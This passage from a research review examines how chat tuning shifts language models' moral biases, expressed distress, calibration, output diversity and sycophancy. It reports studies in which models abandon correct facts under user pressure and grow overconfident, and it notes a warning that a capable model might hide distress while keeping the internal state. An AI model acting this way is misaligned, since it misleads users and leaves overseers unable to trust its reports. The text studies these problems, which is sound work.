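In the dilemmas about groups, the models were more altruistic than the participants. The figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that this altruism was partly a preference for inaction. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as leaving a meeting to help a roommate, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average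 when it meant carrying on as before.

The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the meeting and help the roommate, and also when asked whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping, so its advice depends on how the question is worded. The third study repeated the test with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception to the bias towards "no".

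Separating omission bias from a bias towards answering "no" requires both wordings of the question. Suppose a model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 60 per cent of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It recommends reporting in 20 per cent of answers to the first question and 60 per cent of answers to the second. The average is 40 per cent, so the model leans towards inaction. It also leans towards "no", which it answers 70 per cent of the time on average, whereas a model that gave the same advice under both wordings would average 50 per cent. A model that always answered "no" would recommend reporting in none of its answers to the first question and all of its answers to the second. It would have no overall preference between acting and not acting, but a test that used only the first wording would wrongly show a complete omission bias.

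Even a paired design can mix omission bias with a bias toward answering "no", depending on the pairs. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark of 218 scenarios, counts a model as showing omission bias when it answers "no" under two opposite framings. All eight models it covers showed this bias, to very different degrees, but a model that simply tends to say "no" would also meet the criterion. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides yes-no bias into stance, position, word and verdict.

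### What the Llama comparison supports

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues investigated where the biases came from by comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's chat-tuned version and with Centaur, a version other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat-tuned version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that the other two did not.

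Centaur, a third model, also had further training but does not show the biases, so the content of the tuning seems to matter. But Centaur was tuned on people's choices, and people show almost no bias towards "no", so a model that learned to imitate them was unlikely to acquire one. The comparison therefore rules out the idea that fine-tuning of any kind makes a model say "no", but it doesn't identify which part of Meta's tuning did.

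Maier told Dolan that aligning the model for chatbot use, based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour, had "induced the biases". He also argued that ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases. The paper more cautiously describes the result as "some evidence". That caution is justified because the comparison covers only one family of models and does not separate the steps Meta took after pretraining. Ratings could have caused the biases, but so could example conversations in which an assistant advises against drastic action, or safety data full of refusals. A model that has learned to answer dangerous requests with "no" might also answer "no" to questions where that is the incautious answer. Nobody has tested this last explanation on this pair of models.

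The size of the effect in the base model also matters, but Dolan's account gives the outcome only as present or absent. A base model described as unbiased could therefore still have a weak bias. Random answers could also produce an unbiased score, so control questions in the same yes–no format would help show whether the base model was following the wording at all.

Small changes in presentation can also alter models' moral choices. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues' main result for chat models is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because they repeated it with different dilemmas and wordings. But their evidence about where the biases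 come from is based on far fewer models.

### Distress after repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured free text rather than choices between fixed options. They gave nine chat-tuned models tasks and repeatedly rejected their answers in conversations of three to eight turns. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, so a stronger model couldn't avoid rejection by solving them. Other conversations used factual questions, questions of opinion or requests from real users. The rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), disappointed, sarcastic or aggressive.

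Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. Replies scoring 1 or 2 contain mild apologies, those scoring 5 or 6 contain lines such as "Why is my brain struggling?", and those scoring 9 or 10 break down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Soligo and colleagues count a score of 5 or more as high frustration. Claude models were among those tested, so a Claude judge could have favoured them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated 260 of the replies again, and 78 per cent of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

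Google's open Gemma models showed by far the most distress. In eight-turn conversations, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached high frustration more than 70 per cent of the time. Google's closed Gemini models also showed some distress, while every model from another developer reached high frustration less than 1 per cent of the time. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-question test would have missed most of the behaviour.

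Soligo and colleagues then compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Base models don't reliably keep to a conversation, so the team gave each model the opening of a reply to continue, a method called prefilling. The openings came from 20 conversations in which the tuned Gemma had become highly frustrated, half about puzzles and half about text questions. The team cut Gemma's reply either 20 tokens in, before any emotional language (the *early* cut), or where the first emotional words appeared (the *onset* cut). Claude rewrote the openings to remove Gemma's style, and each model continued each opening 50 times. The judge rated only the new text.

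The base models were broadly similar. On the puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5. On the text questions, which used only the onset cut, high-frustration continuations made up 14 per cent of OLMo's output, 8 per cent of Gemma's and 5 per cent of Qwen's. Although OLMo's base model had the highest rate on these questions, its tuned version was among the calmest models in the study, so ranking the base models would not have predicted which tuned model would have the problem.

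Tuning increased expressed frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two families. After the early cut, the tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6 per cent of continuations, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and 0 per cent for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. The early cut is the fairer test because the opening is neutral, so any distress has to come from the model. Tuning made the behaviour a problem in Gemma but did not create it, since it roughly tripled a tendency that the base model already had.

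The figures of 6 and 2 per cent come from ten puzzle conversations with 50 continuations each. If the 500 continuations were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but one or two conversations that upset Gemma in particular could account for much of it. The team also chose these conversations because the tuned Gemma had become frustrated in them, and choosing ones where Qwen or OLMo had failed might have narrowed the difference between families. The much larger gap in the ordinary conversations, more than 70 per cent against less than 1 per cent, does not depend on that choice. However, that comparison covers only tuned models, and some of them differ from those in the matched pairs, where the team used Qwen 2.5 because the base version of the larger Qwen 3 model was not public.

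### Removing the distress without removing ability

Soligo and colleagues could not see what in Google's post-training had increased the distress, but they tested how easily more training would remove it. They first asked the tuned Gemma to solve impossible puzzles, adding reassuring remarks to the prompts, such as that proving a puzzle impossible also counts as winning. The reassurance lowered the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, but 10.5 per cent of the replies still scored 5 or more. The team kept only the conversations that were calm throughout and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. They then paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

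Across the full set of tests, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The odds of such a reply fell by a factor of about 180, after training on a dataset roughly a thousandth the size of the one used for DPO in Olmo 3. The training data contained only number puzzles, but the effect extended to factual questions, questions of opinion, hostile users and longer conversations. In another test, a model improvised threats and dismissive remarks to provoke a reaction. Gemma's expressed distress in that test fell to about the level of Llama and Qwen models but stayed above OLMo's.

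Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary instruction data, did not reduce expressed distress and slightly increased it in one variant. DPO may have worked better because its pairs included frustrated replies, which the SFT data lacked, although the two runs also differed in their other data and settings.

Gemma's scores did not fall on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning, resistance to common misconceptions or emotional understanding. The emotional understanding test matters because the model could have become calm by losing its ability to understand emotion. Gemma's expressed distress changed greatly with no measured change in ability, so ability did not determine the level of distress. The matched pairs support the same conclusion, because tuning raised expressed distress in some models and lowered it in others of similar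 size.

Testing whether weak and strong models show the behaviour alike would require a series of model sizes under the same tuning, so this result supports only a narrower claim. Soligo and colleagues also observed that larger models' emotional replies are more coherent. Gemma's worst replies became nonsense, while Gemini Flash once said it would stop responding to messages that just called it wrong. Tuning may be the main influence on how often a model expresses distress, with ability mattering more for what it does next.

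DPO did not remove Gemma's ability to produce such text. When the team started the models near the end of an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of the repaired model's continuations still scored 5 or more. This was lower than the rate for the original tuned Gemma and close to the rate for the base model. DPO kept Gemma from starting to write distressed replies, but left it no better than the base model at recovering from one already under way.

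Training on what a model writes might also hide distress without changing whatever produces it inside the network. Soligo and colleagues found that DPO worked when they adjusted only layers 30 to 35, but not when they adjusted only layer 40 and later, which should have been enough if DPO merely filtered the output. A measure of emotion-related activity in the middle layers also fell, even while the model was reading highly frustrated text. The evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers warn that a more capable one might learn to suppress the expression and keep the internal state. They would prefer developers to prevent the problem during the original post-training, and they doubt that almost no emotional expression is the right target for a model under hostile pressure.

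### Why the direction of the effect varies

The effect of chat tuning differs between Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and its effect on reasoning biases also varies by model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies the certainty and belief scores from *Instructed to Bias* to T5 and to OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. In T5, all three scores rise after tuning. In OLMo, the certainty score and the belief score for valid arguments fall significantly, and only the belief score for invalid arguments rises. A study of T5 alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that tuning generally raises all three scores. The paper also swaps tuning data between base models, which a later section describes.

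Tuning can reduce simpler biases as well. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, found that every model favours the first answer in a list, but tuned models do so less than their base versions, and larger models less than smaller ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that tuning barely reduced the preference for the label "A". Both biases are unrelated to the content of the question, so a base model that struggles with the multiple-choice format is more susceptible to them. A reduction after tuning can simply mean that the model has started to process the content of the options. The same improvement could increase its belief bias, since the plausibility of a conclusion can only influence a model that processes its content.

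Chat-tuned models have no single profile of biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites an assessment of eight biases in a broad panel of models, whose answers matched the biased pattern in 18 to 57 per cent of cases. Two models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing effects better than the others but did no better on the remaining biases. Bias can also vary with the prompt. In *OMIT the Action*, instructions to consider moral principles before answering yes or no reduced omission bias and made the answers more consistent, without changing the models' parameters.

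The best evidence that tuning created a new behaviour is the habit of answering "no". People hardly show this habit and the Llama base model reportedly did not, but the chat-tuned version showed it strongly. However, this evidence comes from only one model family, and it is uncertain how well the base model understood the questions. Amplification better fits the certainty effect in Mistral and distress in Gemma, because each base model produced the behaviour under a suitable prompt. Soligo and colleagues had no checkpoints from Google's post-training, so it is unknown whether Gemma's move from 2 to 6 per cent was sudden.

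## Matched pairs: confidence and yielding to pressure

Tuning can also weaken things a base model already does well. Many base models have confidence that matches their accuracy and give varied answers to the same question. Both properties tend to decline when developers turn the models into assistants. The change in confidence affects how easily a model gives up a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one.

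### What calibration means

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Researchers can measure confidence from the model's own words ("I'm 90 per cent sure") or from the probability it assigns to the answer. Most of the work below uses the probability.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90 per cent confidence and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence, and gets 90 and 60 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated. After tuning, it gets the same questions right, but its confidence is now 99 per cent on the first hundred and 85 per cent on the second. A common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

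$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

Here $g$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $n_g$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total number of answers. Tuning has raised the error from zero to 17 points (half of 9 plus half of 25), although accuracy is still 75 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar change in GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's confidence in each option generally matched the chance that the option was correct, and post-training made the match significantly worse. But the average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7 per cent for the base model to 74.0 per cent after RLHF. Comparing a matched pair like this cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible.

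Some of this damage may be superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on an assistant trained with RLHF, which at first looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between any two answers by 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tests. At that setting, 95 per cent confidence in one of two answers (log-odds of 2.94) becomes 76 per cent (log-odds of 1.18). Because this correction is the same for every question and never changes which answer is most probable, it could only work if the tuned model's probabilities still distinguished the questions it was likely to get right from the others. RLHF had mostly made those probabilities too extreme. The paper warns that more intensive training might do damage that a single temperature could not repair.

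### Calibration over meanings

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token. Confidence is harder to measure on an open question because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70 per cent. The team ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Every prompt included five worked examples.

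Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration did not depend significantly on size, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, so on this measure pretraining produces calibration in weak and strong models alike. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the lack of a significant size effect may hold only for this measure.

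Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but the pretraining objective gives them a reason to be. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one answer and 30 per cent on a rival, in cases where the first answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss on that choice is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

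The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. To test this, the team trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the models' own answers. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. A model can't predict its answer in this way when it works through a mathematics problem step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Base models were poorly calibrated in that setting. On school-level problems they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. A change of prompt can therefore make a base model lose its calibration without any tuning.

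A reward for correct answers, on its own, instead favours a model that always gives its highest-scoring reply. In the 60/40 case above, such a model would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52$ per cent for a calibrated one. It therefore gains from certainty even when the evidence is weak.

Many of the chat-tuned models were overconfident, as this argument predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which may explain why it harmed calibration less.

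### Which kind of tuning does the damage

The older *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) instead found that SFT (instruction tuning) significantly damaged calibration. The damage was greater with longer training and with poorly distributed synthetic data, and three rounds of RLHF then did no significant further harm. The two findings may be compatible, because the damage may depend on the SFT data. Replies in that data may confidently state facts that the model has no basis for, and the Mistral model's SFT data may have been a better match for what it knew.

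More recent comparisons mostly attribute worse calibration to preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model in several ways on identical data and found that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For questions with fixed options, the rejected reply in each DPO pair was a randomly chosen wrong option, so every pair trained the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, however uncertain the question was. The starting model was already chat-tuned, so the experiment shows how each kind of further training affects an assistant, but not how the first round affected the base model.

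*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised accuracy more than SFT but left the model overconfident. The proposed reason is that the model already gave its final decision a high probability in nearly all its replies, which left few cautious replies to reward. However, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced the calibration error of preference-tuned models.

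*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through the stages of the Tulu 3 recipe. By the final checkpoint, 3.83 per cent of answers were confident errors, 13.7 times the base model's rate of about 0.3 per cent. The rate had risen by 37 per cent since the DPO stage, and the model's probabilities had become more concentrated at every stage. A model that is confident more often will make more confident errors even if it stays calibrated, so the count overstates the loss of calibration. A user who relies on confident answers would still encounter more false ones.

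How tuning changes confidence depends on the training method and on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained a chat-tuned Qwen model further on mathematics problems, using SFT for one version and reinforcement learning for another. They then tested whether confidence could separate problems the model would solve from those it would not. Reinforcement learning moved the useful information to a later point in the reply. Before any reasoning, that version's confidence did worse than chance, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. After the reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of all. A vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a vote among all of them. The same filter made the SFT version's results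 worse.

The format of a conversation may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The paper also attributes the problem to benchmarks that give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so that guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Developers who select models on such benchmarks will tend to choose ones that guess confidently.

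### Fewer different answers

The reweighting that makes a preference-tuned model more confident also makes its replies less varied. Suppose that four replies to a request for a story are equally likely before preference tuning, and that their rewards divided by $\beta$ are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reweighting formula for preference tuning gives them probabilities of 3, 9, 24 and 64 per cent. All four are still possible, but the effective number of different replies (the exponential of the entropy) has fallen from 4 to 2.6.

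Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, were among the first to measure this loss of diversity carefully. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT version's, both in wording and in meaning. A third measure, which counts how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF version's summaries of different posts were also more alike, though by much less.

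Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF, so their results do not show what SFT had already done to the base model. In theory, a larger KL penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety, but when they increased it, both performance and variety fell.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The versions follow three training routes from the same base model. *Think* writes out its reasoning before it answers, *Instruct* answers directly, and *RL-Zero* is trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

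| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same three stages had different effects on the Think and Instruct routes, so the method alone does not determine where variety is lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in Think to its SFT data, which came from only two other models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's SFT, used replies from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. More tuning can therefore reverse part of the narrowing. But the routes differ in starting point as well as data, and nobody has yet tested the effect of changing only the data.

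The tuned models used at least as many different phrases as the base model, but they used them to say much the same thing. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety in meaning, so the narrowing comes from the trained parameters rather than the reasoning format.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right on 56 per cent of single attempts and Think on 93 per cent. Given 16 attempts, however, every version solved 94 to 97 per cent of the problems at least once. The base model could already solve nearly all of them, and tuning made it do so reliably. To separate real narrowing from fewer errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct outputs only. They found that 83 per cent of the original loss remained on a test of following format instructions, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and less than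 10 per cent on one of two programming tests.

The narrowing matters most on questions with no single correct answer. On a set of contested topics, Think's answers had 78 per cent less variety than the base model's. They still contradicted one another fairly often, but the team could not tell whether Think was expressing different views or just incoherent. A judging model preferred the stories from both fully tuned versions to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, although the tuned versions' stories were far more alike.

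Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT and DPO each reduce the variety of replies for a different reason. SFT on replies from a few similar sources teaches the model to reproduce that narrow range. DPO then lowers the probability of less favoured replies, which has a large effect if the model still gives varied answers and little effect if SFT has already made them uniform. Other researchers they cite attribute the loss of variety to the chat template, or argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets a single kind of reply by design.

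### Truth margin and the push from a user

Higher confidence can help when a user argues for a false answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how often 56 open models abandoned a fact under pressure. The models had 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, came from six families (OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Llama 3.2), and included 23 matched pairs.

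Each item was a question with two options, the true answer and a plausible false one. The team kept an item only if the model preferred the true answer without pressure and had also given it at least once in 20 free-form replies, so that a wrong answer under pressure would reflect a change of answer rather than ignorance. They averaged over both orders of the options.

The main measure is the log-odds of the true answer $a$ against the false answer $b$:

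$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

Its value without pressure, $S_0$, is the *truth margin*. Its value under pressure is $S_t$, and the difference $\Delta S_t = S_t - S_0$ shows the model's *manipulation sensitivity*, or how far the pressure moves it. The answer flips when the push towards the false answer is larger than the truth margin:

$$-\Delta S_t > S_0$$

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, the options are Canberra and Sydney, and the model's truth margin is 2. The user says it is Sydney, with increasing certainty. (The numbers are invented.)

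| User's certainty | Push | $S_t$ | Probability of Canberra | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0 | 2.0 | 88% | Canberra |
| Very unsure | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | Canberra |
| Fairly unsure | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% | Canberra |
| Fairly sure | 1.9 | 0.1 | 52% | Canberra |
| Very sure | 2.3 | −0.3 | 43% | Sydney |

The log-odds fall smoothly, but the answer switches only at the last step. A second model with a truth margin of 6 would still answer Canberra after a push of 5, even though the pressure had moved its log-odds more than twice as far as the first model's. A flip rate alone would make the second model look less sensitive to pressure.

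Of the 13 kinds of pressure in the study, eight endorsed the false answer. An expert's endorsement flipped the most answers, 55 per cent. A very sure user flipped 47 per cent, a random person's testimonial 46 per cent, a bribe 33 per cent and a majority opinion 21 per cent. Even a very unsure user flipped 17 per cent. The other five were controls in which, for example, users said they were professors or children but suggested no answer. Each flipped less than 1 per cent, so the effect comes from endorsing a false answer and not from social details in the prompt.

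### What tuning changed under pressure

On identical items, the base models flipped 23.3 per cent of their answers and the tuned models 16.3 per cent. De Marez and colleagues also compared the two models in each pair under the kind of pressure that most often made each one flip, and the tuned model flipped less often in 17 of the 23 pairs. The effect varied with model size. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the median change was 42 percentage points where tuning raised the flip rate and 9 points where tuning lowered it.

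The overall drop of 7 points is therefore an average of opposite effects. It is statistically significant when the uncertainty is calculated across questions, but not when it is calculated across model pairs. An earlier comparison of three open model families in longer dialogues found no clear effect of post-training on sycophancy, which is less surprising if the direction of the effect depends on model size.

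The tuned models' advantage came from a larger truth margin. Tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 47,000. The tuned models were also more sensitive to pressure on the raw scale, moving further by a median of 2.67.

The raw figures partly reflect a change of scale, because the tuned models' truth margins were 3.9 times as spread out as the base models'. Multiplying every log-odds value by four would make both the margins and the pushes four times as large without changing any answer. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's values by the spread of its own truth margins. The gain in margin was still large, at 1.10 standard deviations, so the tuned models started further from the threshold. The difference in sensitivity shrank to 0.15 in the tuned models' favour, with an uncertainty range across model pairs of −0.19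 to 0.49. Relative to their own confidence, the tuned models were not detectably better or worse at resisting a push.

A larger margin did not help equally against every kind of pressure. Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 points when users stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the prompt cited other people or experts, but by only 0.7 points for bribes. With bribes, 327 answers that had flipped in the base models held after tuning, but 301 that had held now flipped. The margin grew for a typical item, but flips depend on the items near the threshold, and those moved in both directions.

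From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median truth margin grew by 2.88 for base models and 7.68 for tuned ones. Larger tuned models were also less sensitive to pressure, while larger base models were slightly more sensitive, so flip rates fell steadily with size among tuned models but stayed roughly flat among base models. Base models still improved with size, since the larger model kept the higher log-odds for the truth in 81 per cent of comparisons under pressure. In tuned models of 2 billion parameters or fewer, sensitivity was worse even relative to their confidence, which helps to explain the reversals.

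To check whether margin and sensitivity explain why tuning helps large models more than small ones, the team simulated flip rates as if base and tuned models had the same average margin and the same average sensitivity. In the simulation, the interaction between size and tuning explained about 80 per cent less of the variation between models (uncertainty range 55 to 92 per cent). Differences in margin and sensitivity therefore account for most of the reversal with size.

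Base models gave up nearly a quarter of the facts they had preferred, so factual sycophancy under these conditions is clearly not an artefact of tuning. The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, because the paired analysis contains 28,704 observations but only 87 distinct questions. Each question had two options, whereas a free-form reply would let a model hedge or object. The tuned models also received their chat template, so part of the difference could come from the format. The results do not carry over to opinion sycophancy, because a question of opinion has no true answer for a model to prefer by any margin. Opinion sycophancy grew with model size in some series of base models.

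### One change with two effects

Raising a model's confidence can worsen its calibration while making it more resistant to pressure. Suppose a model prefers the right option on 80 of 100 two-option questions and the wrong one on the other 20, always by a margin of 1.4 in log-odds. Its confidence is 80 per cent, so it is calibrated. Tuning then raises every margin to 4 without changing any answer. Confidence is now 98 per cent, and the model is overconfident by 18 points. But a push of 2 towards the false option, which would have flipped all 80 correct answers before tuning, now flips none.

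The 20 wrong answers have also become firmer, and a user would find them harder to correct. De Marez and colleagues could not observe this drawback because they excluded every item on which the model initially preferred the false answer.

They warn that methods for reducing overconfidence might shrink the truth margin and so make models more sycophantic, and that accuracy and calibration scores would not reveal the change. They did not test this. The risk probably depends on the method. Raising the temperature divides margins and pushes by the same number, so it can improve calibration without changing which option is more probable under pressure, although sampled answers would vary more. Retraining a model to be less sure of particular answers could reduce its margins without reducing the pushes. Measuring one model's flip rate before and after each kind of correction would show whether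 the trade-off exists.

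## Sycophancy followed through the stages of training

A matched pair shows only the combined effect of everything a developer did after pretraining. Some developers also release checkpoints from the stages in between, which let researchers see where a behaviour appeared and whether it developed gradually or all at once. The Allen Institute has released them for its OLMo models and for Tulu 3, which it trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Hugging Face has released them for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. In the autumn of 2026, three groups used such checkpoints to study when models become sycophantic. Their results weaken the explanation, common since 2023, that preference tuning is mostly responsible.

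### The case against preference tuning

The main evidence for that explanation came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2023. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used them in a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. This was one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer the more truthful reply.

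The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their choices may reflect difficulty spotting a well-argued falsehood more than a liking for agreement. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

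Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. The researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed, and they attributed sycophancy only "in part" to human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) points out that later papers often repeated the human-preference explanation without testing the earlier stages.

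### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues ran three existing tests on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Tulu 3 (8 billion), starting with the base models. SycEval uses questions in mathematics and medicine. When the model answers correctly, a user objects, first with a simple denial and then with claims of authority, reasons and citations. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The opinion test uses the questions by Perez and colleagues described earlier. ELEPHANT consists largely of requests for advice, and it scores replies for comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. Language models judged the replies in all three tests, so the scores are rates of choices, not log-odds.

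The base models gave up their correct answers most often, in 59 to 78 per cent of cases. On the other two tests, the SFT models scored higher than the base models, although most of the rise in SmolLM3's opinion score came during mid-training. The sharpest rise was on ELEPHANT, where the SFT models comforted users and avoided direct guidance far more than the base models did. Even the base models usually accepted a user's assumptions. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

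SmolLM3's SycEval score was 65.9 per cent in the base model, 24.5 per cent after mid-training and 53.4 per cent after SFT. A comparison of only the base and SFT models would show a fall of 12.5 points, but not that mid-training had removed most of the behaviour and SFT had brought much of it back.

Yang and colleagues stress that every SFT model already had at least 92 per cent of its later score after preference tuning. On the opinion test, that ratio understates what preference tuning did, because a score of 50 per cent is neutral. Tulu 3 went from 72.1 per cent in the base model to 84.8 after SFT and 92.0 after DPO. In percentage points, SFT added 12.7 and DPO 7.2. Converted to log-odds, the three scores are 0.95, 1.72 and 2.44, so the two stages added almost the same amount. (The log-odds of an average rate can differ from the average log-odds, so this is only a rough check.)

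The largest increase after SFT came in Olmo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning mostly on tasks that a program can check, when its opinion score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. But in that stage a language model also scored Olmo 3's general chat replies, and it may have given higher scores to replies that agreed with the user, much as human raters do, though nobody has tested this.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the sycophancy. In each final model they identified a direction in its internal activity that goes with agreeing answers, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models had been trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data. But counting examples is a poor way to compare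 the stages, because DPO uses the difference between two replies. In all three families the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones, so DPO pushed the models towards agreement by this measure. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words and named characters, which suggests that the direction may partly track a warm tone.

### Following a claim and abandoning an answer

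A sycophantic model can follow a claim included in the question, or drop its answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two behaviours separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 had separate checkpoints after SFT and DPO. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the study compared the base model with the released chat version.

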